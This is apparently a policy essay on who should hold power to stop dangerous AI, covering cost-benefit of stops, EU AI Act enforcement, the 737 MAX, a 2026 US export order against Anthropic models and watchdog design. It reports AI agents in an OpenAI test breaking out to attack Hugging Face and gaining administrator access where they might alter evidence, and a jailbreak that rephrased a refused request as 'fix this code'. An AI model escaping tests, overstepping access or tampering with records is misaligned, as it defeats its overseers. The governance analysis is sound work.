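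A practical weakness of the proposal is that a cloud company may not know which of a customer's thousands of programs belong to the dangerous agent. It can easily cut off the whole account, and if it has to choose quickly, it may shut down all of the programs. The power would work best when operators had labelled their agents in advance and worst when they were hiding them.

### How likely must the danger be?

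A regulator that can choose among several orders has to decide how much evidence each one needs. Suppose a stop costs *K* and would avert a loss *L* that will otherwise occur with probability *p*. The expected benefit of stopping is *p* × *L*, so a stop pays when

*p* > *K*/*L*.

If a stop costs $1 billion and would avert a $100 billion loss, it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. A slowdown that costs $100 million and averts the same loss is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 0.1%. A regulator that can order the slowdown can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

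On those figures nobody would ever choose the stop, because the slowdown achieves the same result for less. A slowdown is more likely to avert only part of the loss. If it averts 60%, the expected results are as follows:

| Chance of disaster | Slowdown | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | loss of $40 million | loss of $900 million | leave it running |
| 1% | gain of $500 million | break even | slow down |
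| 5% | gain of $2.9 billion | gain of $4 billion | stop |

The slowdown is now worthwhile when the danger is above about 0.17%, and the stop becomes the better choice above 2.25%. A regulator that could only stop systems or leave them alone would do nothing about dangers just below 1%, even though slowing those systems would be well worthwhile. But a slowdown that averted less than 10% of the loss would need stronger evidence to justify it than the stop would.

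The weak point of this calculation is *p*, because nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened. If a regulator stops 100 systems, believing that each has a 3% chance of disaster, when the true chance is 0.1%, it spends $100 billion to avert an expected loss of $10 billion. An official could also justify stopping almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. If *L* is $100 trillion, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough. The law should therefore require evidence of a specific danger, however large the possible loss.

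*K* can be hard to estimate too, because the harm from a stop may continue after the stop ends. When the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell by about 71% and two drillers later went bankrupt. A suspended AI service might lose its customers permanently, and hospitals that depend on it might harm patients during the suspension. Perez would reduce this harm in advance by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI.

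The formula also treats the decision as final, but a regulator can revise it. A day's slowdown may give investigators time to find out that the alarm was false or that the danger is much worse than they thought. This is another reason to order a mild measure early, unless the harm is likely to spread that day. But a developer that expects every warning to bring a costly halt may stop looking for warnings.

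### From principles to detail

Broad powers leave developers uncertain about what they have to do. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues describe a spectrum from broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to detailed requirements, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. They recommend starting near the broad end, with regulators closely overseeing how developers apply the principles, and adding detail over time. Governments would also urgently need to build up their regulators' expertise.

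For example, a law could first require developers to keep AI agents off other people's computers during testing. Officials would watch how several companies tried to do this. Once they knew which methods worked, they could require those and leave the general principle to cover everything else. This fits Kaplow's reasoning about when a rule is worth writing.

The recommendation depends on three assumptions: that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The July breach supports the first two but casts some doubt on the third. OpenAI knew more about its test than any official could have, yet its staff saw the warnings and let the test continue. Developers may be the best people to invent safeguards but not to judge when to use them, so the principle would achieve little without the close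 oversight.

A principle can also weaken as officials apply it. Reed and colleagues describe how British financial firms have a strict duty to achieve certain outcomes for their customers, so a firm that fails is in breach whatever the reason. But regulators also publish guidance, and a firm that followed it and still failed may only have to do better in future, which makes the duty closer to one of diligence. Reed and colleagues see a different problem in the EU AI Act, which is so detailed that officials can check that a company carried out every required step without asking whether the steps made the system safer.

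### Why inspecting afterwards is not enough

Most regulators supervise companies by examining reports and records after the event. Reed and colleagues argue that this fails for AI agents. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an agent's decision, and the agent's explanation of its reasoning may be plausible but false. Even when investigators identify a breach, they may learn little about whether the same agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. Companies also have a reason not to look closely, because detailed monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem.

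Supervision should therefore happen while the system is running. Reed and colleagues want human reviewers to have live access to logs, test results and documentation, along with clear ways to escalate a problem and possibly the authority to suspend the system. Much of this would need automation, and a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has recommended that the regulator develop AI agents for supervision.

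The conclusion is right about prevention but too pessimistic about learning from failures. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could still reconstruct much of the July attack, and their findings can help developers design better tests. But the findings came too late to help Hugging Face, so a regulator that wants to stop a runaway process needs to see it in progress.

### The EU's AI Office so far

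Europe has gone furthest towards creating a regulator of this kind for frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It acts through its AI Office, and the law sets out a sequence of steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can require documents and other information from a provider.
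2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

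The fourth power backs up the other three, because the Commission can fine a provider for supplying false information, refusing access or ignoring an order. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The panel can issue a formal alert about a model, but Perez points out that it cannot force a company to give it access or force the Commission to act.

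Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August, in two groups. One group covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

It is unclear how far these requests bound the companies. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply.

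*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. The same month, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to make sure that the Commission followed its requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines, and that it developed its own ability to check companies' claims.

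So everything the AI Office is publicly known to have done by early December belongs to the first of the four steps. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a careful case may serve it better than a rushed order that a court later cancels. But Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

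So far, the Commission has worked at a pace better suited to investigating incidents than to stopping them as they happen. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and the Commission was still asking about the summer's incidents four months later. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the market, but that power might not extend to an internal test like OpenAI's.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

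The FAA had very broad power over the 737 MAX and could ground it without going to court. Its grounding order of 13 March 2019 took effect immediately and covered every MAX operated by a US airline or flying in US airspace. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again.

But the order came after two crashes. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European regulator the day after that. The FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act.

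The FAA had also left much of the original safety work to Boeing. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that an aircraft meets the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The system behind both crashes could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful late in development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. The FAA could ground any aircraft it thought dangerous, but it relied on the manufacturer for the information it needed to identify the danger.

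It was reasonable for the FAA to delegate some of the work, because Boeing had far more engineers who knew the aircraft and the FAA could not have repeated everything they did. But the FAA could have kept the most safety-critical systems for its own staff and required Boeing to report every significant change to those systems. An AI regulator will face the same choice about what to delegate, since a developer will always know its newest model better than the officials do.

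The FAA handled the aircraft's return much more carefully. It kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had set new pilot training. By then the FAA knew what had gone wrong and was under worldwide scrutiny. An AI regulator would need to be that careful before the first disaster, when the evidence is weaker and the company is asking to continue.

### Staff, access and speed

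A regulator needs people who can design tests, read an agent's logs and tell an excuse from an explanation. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough of them, and suspect that the expertise may exist only inside the major AI companies. They suggest that the law might require those companies to analyse risks to the whole system themselves. Microsoft, which funded their research, is one of the companies that might do this work. The 737 MAX is a good reason for caution. Even if a company supplies the analysis, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice errors in the analysis.

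There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one post at an emergency desk staffed around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Even a small desk with two technical experts and a lawyer would need at least 15 people, and none of them would have time for routine inspections.

The regulator's access has to include models that a company uses only internally, because the July attack began in an internal test. Gaps in a regulator's remit can make its powers ineffective. When Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated illegal AI-generated images on X, it could examine how X protected its users from them but not how the separate Grok service created them. An AI regulator should also have copies of essential records that the agents cannot reach, because in July agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems,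 where they might have altered the evidence.

How fast a regulator must act depends on the danger. Two weeks passed between OpenAI's June alarm and the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator told of the alarm within a day would have had time to ask questions and order a pause. Once the attack began, it would have had to act within hours. The Kill Switch bill requires consultations before an order, which might be possible in an afternoon but not in five minutes.

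No official can follow a process that does its damage in seconds, so the regulator has to approve a specific rule for halting it in advance and let the operator or an automatic monitor carry out the halt. After the first few minutes, officials can review the halt and use their own judgement to decide whether to end it.

Perez adds that the authority should be able to work without the AI systems it may have to stop. For instance, if its staff use a commercial model to read developers' logs and then order that model to be shut down, they could be unable to check whether the order had worked.

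## What are the dangers of giving one authority the power to stop AI?

An authority that can halt a dangerous AI system within hours can also halt a harmless one. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from all customers worldwide. Officials and the company still disagree about how serious the danger was.

### The order of 12 June

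Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber-defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

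At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its main instruction, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

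Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a German engineer working in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

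### What was the evidence?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, they took open-source code with known security flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked the model to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did.

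On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. It also objected that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the order (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions about it in Congress in July (S&P Global, 2026). Their accounts differ from Anthropic's on almost every important point.

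| Disputed point | Officials and their allies | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Sacks: it could make a cyber weapon work | It revealed minor flaws that other models also find |
| Could Anthropic have avoided the order? | Sacks: it refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 | It got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details |
| What was the order based on? | Kessler: the government's own assessment of the risks | The Amazon report |

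Anthropic has the better evidence on the first point. It later tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. These are the company's own tests of its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. Anthropic showed the report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity.

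Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see which government assessment Kessler meant.

The order looks like a wrongful stop on the public evidence, but the government may have had evidence that it did not publish. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention the exploit code, which appears only in its account of 30 June. Officials may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

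### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export law to control access to an AI model before.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One is a regulation on technology for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order applied to people of every foreign nationality. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

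Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. Export law most clearly covers the model's parameters. But Anthropic's customers never receive these, so controlling the parameters would affect only the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some who are needed to fix the safeguards. The law might also cover particular answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. The case for treating all use of the model as an export is the weakest. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

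The government could reply that access can amount to a transfer. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because under the department's own rules the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein was more willing to find a plausible basis for the order, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

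Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law on emerging technology requires. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the main legal question may go unanswered.

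### What the executive order allows

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on AI innovation and security. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

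Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find a problem.

But section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including export control, so the executive order neither authorised nor prevented the June letter. Rostoum adds that both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so cooperating with the voluntary process gave Anthropic no protection. Kessler has since told Congress that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's path, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer now has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

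### The return

Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department began to produce results after two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

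Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity in return for having the controls lifted.

### Secret reasons and political motives

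As happened in June, an official who stops an AI system without giving reasons leaves its developer not knowing what to repair, other developers not knowing whether they will be next, and the public unable to judge whether the official acted on good evidence.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that every passing day showed he had been right to throw the company out of his department. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other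 models with comparable abilities.

Even Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former member of the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme view of national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some later events fit the second explanation better. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The case doesn't prove that officials abused their power, but an abuse might have looked much the same from outside.

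The usual remedy for secrecy is a written finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models are to pose the same threat. Officials who already have the evidence could write a first version in an hour or two. The department would have to keep some details secret, because other people could learn to use a bypass from a full description, but it could share them privately with the company.

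A statute could guard against political use of this power by listing the dangers that justify a stop and requiring the official to explain why comparable models may keep running. Legislators would need months to write the list, but that need not delay any particular order. Comparing models could delay an order, since Anthropic's staff and the government took more than two weeks just to review the Amazon evidence. In an emergency, a full comparison would have to follow the stop.

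### A ban that reached the defenders

Officials worried about foreign attackers, but their order also took the models away from defenders. Allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and losing it stunted their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Attackers could still use Kimi K2.7 or any other model the order didn't cover. Rostoum notes that defenders repeatedly look for a flaw, fix it and test the repair, which is what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

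Whether the order was too broad depends partly on what it was meant to prevent. Hoefer describes two tests a government might apply. The first is whether a model lets adversaries do something they could not do with other tools. Under that test, officials would seldom intervene. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. That would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may wait too long.

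The broader test makes sense for parameters, which an adversary could copy once and keep. It makes much less sense for one bypass of a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can block the technique, close suspicious accounts or switch off the cybersecurity functions. A law could require officials to choose the narrowest order likely to work. When they didn't know which order would be enough, finding out would take time, so they would need permission to stop the whole model for a day or two in the meantime. Weighing the harm a stop does against the loss it averts also implies that officials should issue milder orders when the evidence is weaker.

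*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that regulation can make AI more dangerous by directing safety work at the wrong things. In a small example from June, Anthropic had to spend time blocking a technique that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new, and the fix made the product worse for honest programmers. The post also warns that heavy regulation can weaken the country that imposes it relative to others. Similarly, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the June order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home.

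### Capture by large firms

Regulatory capture happens when an authority comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Marcus warned a Senate hearing about it in May 2023. He feared that new rules would look strict but achieve little, except to impose costs that only the biggest companies could pay. The 2023 post similarly predicts that regulation will tend to give more power to the companies pushing hardest for more capable AI. Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to capture its regulators.

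The order is a poor example of regulatory capture. If Anthropic was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit, it failed badly. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, also stood to lose when its own researchers' report led to the withdrawal. The settlement is more worrying. Anthropic promised the government early access to important models, technical staff to work beside its evaluators and a large amount of computing power for testing. If officials come to expect this from every developer, a company with thirty employees will struggle to provide it.

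Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would consider how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. These criteria are sensible, but the first would give a low score to any weakness that rival models share, and Anthropic's main argument in June was that rival models shared the weakness. This is why a company should not write the test that decides whether its own product stays on the market.

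Large firms can weaken an authority's power to stop AI as well as use it against their competitors. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that, before Trump signed the order, industry representatives argued that a longer review period would slow their releases.

A public body could write the severity scale instead, with input from small developers and independent researchers. Officials could also publish the interests of anyone whose complaint leads to an order. Wider consultation might delay the scale by several months, but it would not delay an emergency stop if officials could use an interim version.

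### Losing the people who understand the evidence

Regulators who rely on the industry's staff and equipment may gradually lose the ability to work without them. The Federal Aviation Administration's dependence on Boeing showed how serious that can be. Anthropic's promised help could improve the government's tests now, but government evaluators who learn to test AI on a developer's computers may find it hard to check that developer's claims, and some will probably leave to work for it.

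The person who signed the June order also worked in a different part of the department from CAISI, which could test models. When a member of Congress asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job. Hoefer doubts that the agencies making such decisions can judge what a frontier model adds to existing tools. Establishing that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards that broader test whether or not it is the right one. If agencies lost skill, they would therefore probably make more wrongful stops.

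One remedy is to require a technical body, with its own budget and computers, to sign a finding before officials can extend an emergency order. Its staff should be able to disagree in writing with the minister or secretary who issued the order. Requiring the finding only for extensions avoids delaying an urgent stop, which might otherwise wait for days while staff ran tests, but some harmless systems will be off for those days.

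### A service that can vanish overnight

The June order also changed how other governments see American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, warned afterwards that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, a week before the order, Trump had told the national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The government then made Anthropic disable one that American allies depended on.

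Customers would need a fallback even if no government could stop AI, because a developer can also withdraw a model or go bankrupt. A single authority makes the problem worse because it can remove several suppliers' models at once. A hospital that keeps a second American model in case the first company's fails would still lose both if an order covered them.

With three days' notice, most customers could move to another model and avoid serious disruption, but an attacker would have the same three days. Exempting critical users would be better. Lutnick did this on 26 June, when he restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations. He could have done it on 12 June if the department had already had a list of hospitals, utilities and cyber-defenders that had a safe way to keep using it. Keeping such a list would not delay the response to an emergency, but every exemption leaves the system running somewhere,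 and an official who isn't sure what is wrong with it may be afraid to grant any.

### Stop first, justify soon afterwards

Most of these safeguards take time, and how much that matters depends on how fast the danger grows. If a process doubles in size every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies it by

2^(*t*/*d*).

If a runaway AI process doubles every six hours, it grows by about 12% in the hour an official spends writing reasons for a decision, and 16-fold by a hearing the next day. If a judge takes a week to review the case, the process would in theory grow 268 million-fold, though it would run out of computers long before then.

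The law should therefore require very little before an emergency stop and much more soon after it. American surveillance law already works like this. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges can read secret evidence, which answers the objection that officials cannot explain themselves without making it public. But their hearings usually include only the government's lawyers. A court for AI stops should also hear the developer.

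Export law gives companies much less protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they misjudged the evidence.

A statute could combine the safeguards in a timetable. The last column applies an invented one to the June order.

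| Time after the order | What the law would require | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A page naming the system, the danger and the legal ground | 12 June |
| 24 hours | The technical evidence goes to the developer | 13 June |
| 3 days | A technical body reports on the danger, and on whether a narrower order would do | 15 June |
| 7 days | A judge hears both sides | 19 June |
| 14 days | The order lapses unless the judge has extended it | 26 June |

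If the judge had found the evidence too weak on 19 June, Anthropic could have restored Fable 5 eleven days before Lutnick lifted the controls. If the government had shown that the danger was real, the stop would have continued, and critics would have had less reason to object. Each deadline also has a drawback. Officials investigating an attack would have to spend part of the first week preparing for court, and a judge without technical training might end a stop too early.

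Perez would require every emergency order to state the conditions for restarting, but Lutnick's letter stated none. During the talks, officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's eventual promises went well beyond blocking the Amazon technique and also covered future releases. A company whose main product is off the market is under pressure to accept almost any condition, so a statute should allow only conditions that relate to the danger behind the stop. Officials may not know the right conditions on the first day. They could set them after the technical report, but a slow investigation could then prolong the shutdown.

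### Should companies hold the switch instead?

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana would leave the power to stop AI with the companies that develop it. This would remove most of the dangers of a single authority. No official could punish a company by shutting down its model, a mistake at one developer would not affect the others, and the person deciding would understand the system.

But leaving the power to stop AI with the companies would bring back the problem that the power is supposed to solve. OpenAI could have stopped its agents when they were heading for Hugging Face, but its staff decided not to. Anthropic may have been right to keep Fable 5 on sale in June, but it would have been tempted to keep selling it even if the bypass had been serious. Companies should be able to stop their own models, but that doesn't settle what should happen when they refuse.

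In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier raise a more basic objection to current proposals, warning that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause development. Such widespread fear could push Congress to create this power before it has answered these questions.

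The June case can also support the opposite conclusion. No statute gave the Commerce Department the power to shut down AI models, yet it caused a worldwide shutdown with a letter. If Congress refuses to create a formal power, officials can still shut models down by stretching older laws that were written for other purposes and have weaker safeguards. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process for it. Anthropic agrees. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

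Kessler resisted the call for more rules, telling Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. An official who can act by private letter has some useful flexibility, particularly against unforeseen dangers. But a statute could preserve much of that flexibility by letting the official order an immediate stop and give the reasons later.

But if Congress passed something like the AI Kill Switch Act and left export law as it is, an official who disliked the new safeguards could avoid them by sending another "is informed" letter. To prevent this, the statute would also have to bar officials from using export controls to shut down a model that a company already offers to the public, except under the same deadlines and court review.

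## Can many independent watchdogs do the job instead?

Spreading oversight among many organisations would make it harder for one official or one company to decide alone whether an AI system is dangerous. But most watchdogs can only look, report and advise, and each sees a different part of a developer's work.

### What each watchdog can see and do

Auditors see what their contract allows, such as documents, test results and sometimes the model itself. If they find a problem, they can refuse to sign a favourable report. Government test institutes, like CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, can also use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. They can usually test a model only if the developer agrees.

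Researchers can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. University researchers studying AI often have only the public version of a model, and the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* how little this reveals. They can send a chatbot hundreds of prompts about self-harm and count the dangerous answers, but they cannot tell how often real users ask such questions, which filters affected the answers, or whether the developer changed the model the next day.

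Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could watch training and internal tests as they happen. This access would be important because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test that no customer, researcher or journalist could see.

Employees may know even more. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes that California's SB 53 protects those who report serious risks. A panel advising the state wants to extend that protection to contractors and former employees. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. Journalists can publish what a whistleblower tells them, but they can rarely check it against the developer's records.

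Insurers have their own money at risk. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and an AI insurer could likewise charge less to a developer that regularly tests its shutdown mechanism. If the law required insurance, an insurer could take a system out of use by refusing to cover it. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it has little reason to guard against the largest disasters in particular.

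### Five watchdogs with one source

Suppose five watchdogs each have a 60% chance of catching a particular problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose that all five rely on the same information from the developer, which reveals the problem 60% of the time. Either all of them catch it or none does, so they miss it 40% of the time, and adding more watchdogs with the same information wouldn't change that.

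A second source of information would help much more. If one of the five could also read the agents' logs and had an independent 60% chance of finding the problem there, the group would miss it only 16% of the time.

The METR and Redwood investigation of the July attack shows how hard it is to get a separate source of evidence. The investigators worked at OpenAI, using OpenAI's records. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their findings may still be right, but if OpenAI's records were incomplete, a second group reading them would probably have missed the same things.

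More watchdogs also raise more false alarms. Suppose that each of the five independent watchdogs wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems. An official could act on the first alarm or wait until several watchdogs agreed:

| Alarms needed | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 23% |
| Two | 9% | 2% |
| Three | 32% | 0.1% |

One alarm might therefore justify an inspection or a slowdown, while an official might wait for a second alarm before ordering a full stop. This only works if the watchdogs have different evidence, because if all five read the same misleading report, their five alarms are no more convincing than one.

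### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to create more watchdogs and supervise them. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each AI developer must hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements. The government treats a developer in good standing with its regulator as compliant.

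For example, the government might require that agents being tested never break into anyone else's computers. One private regulator might make its customers run tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet. Another might allow a connection but install its own monitor. The government would compare how often agents escaped under each method, and could suspend or cancel the licence of a regulator whose method failed.

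Hadfield sees two problems with the current arrangements. First, there is no settled science of testing AI, and creating one will take a lot of money and skilled people, which private firms may attract more easily than public agencies. Second, governments have left companies and industry-led standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulatory market would return that decision to the government and leave the technical methods to specialists.

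Competition could improve those methods. A regulator that invented a cheaper test could charge less and win customers, and one better at recognising false alarms would delay fewer releases. Regulators would also have a reason to tell the government if a competitor was understating a risk. Hadfield thinks these regulators would probably be no easier for companies to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder, since fees could pay for expertise that public budgets do not cover.

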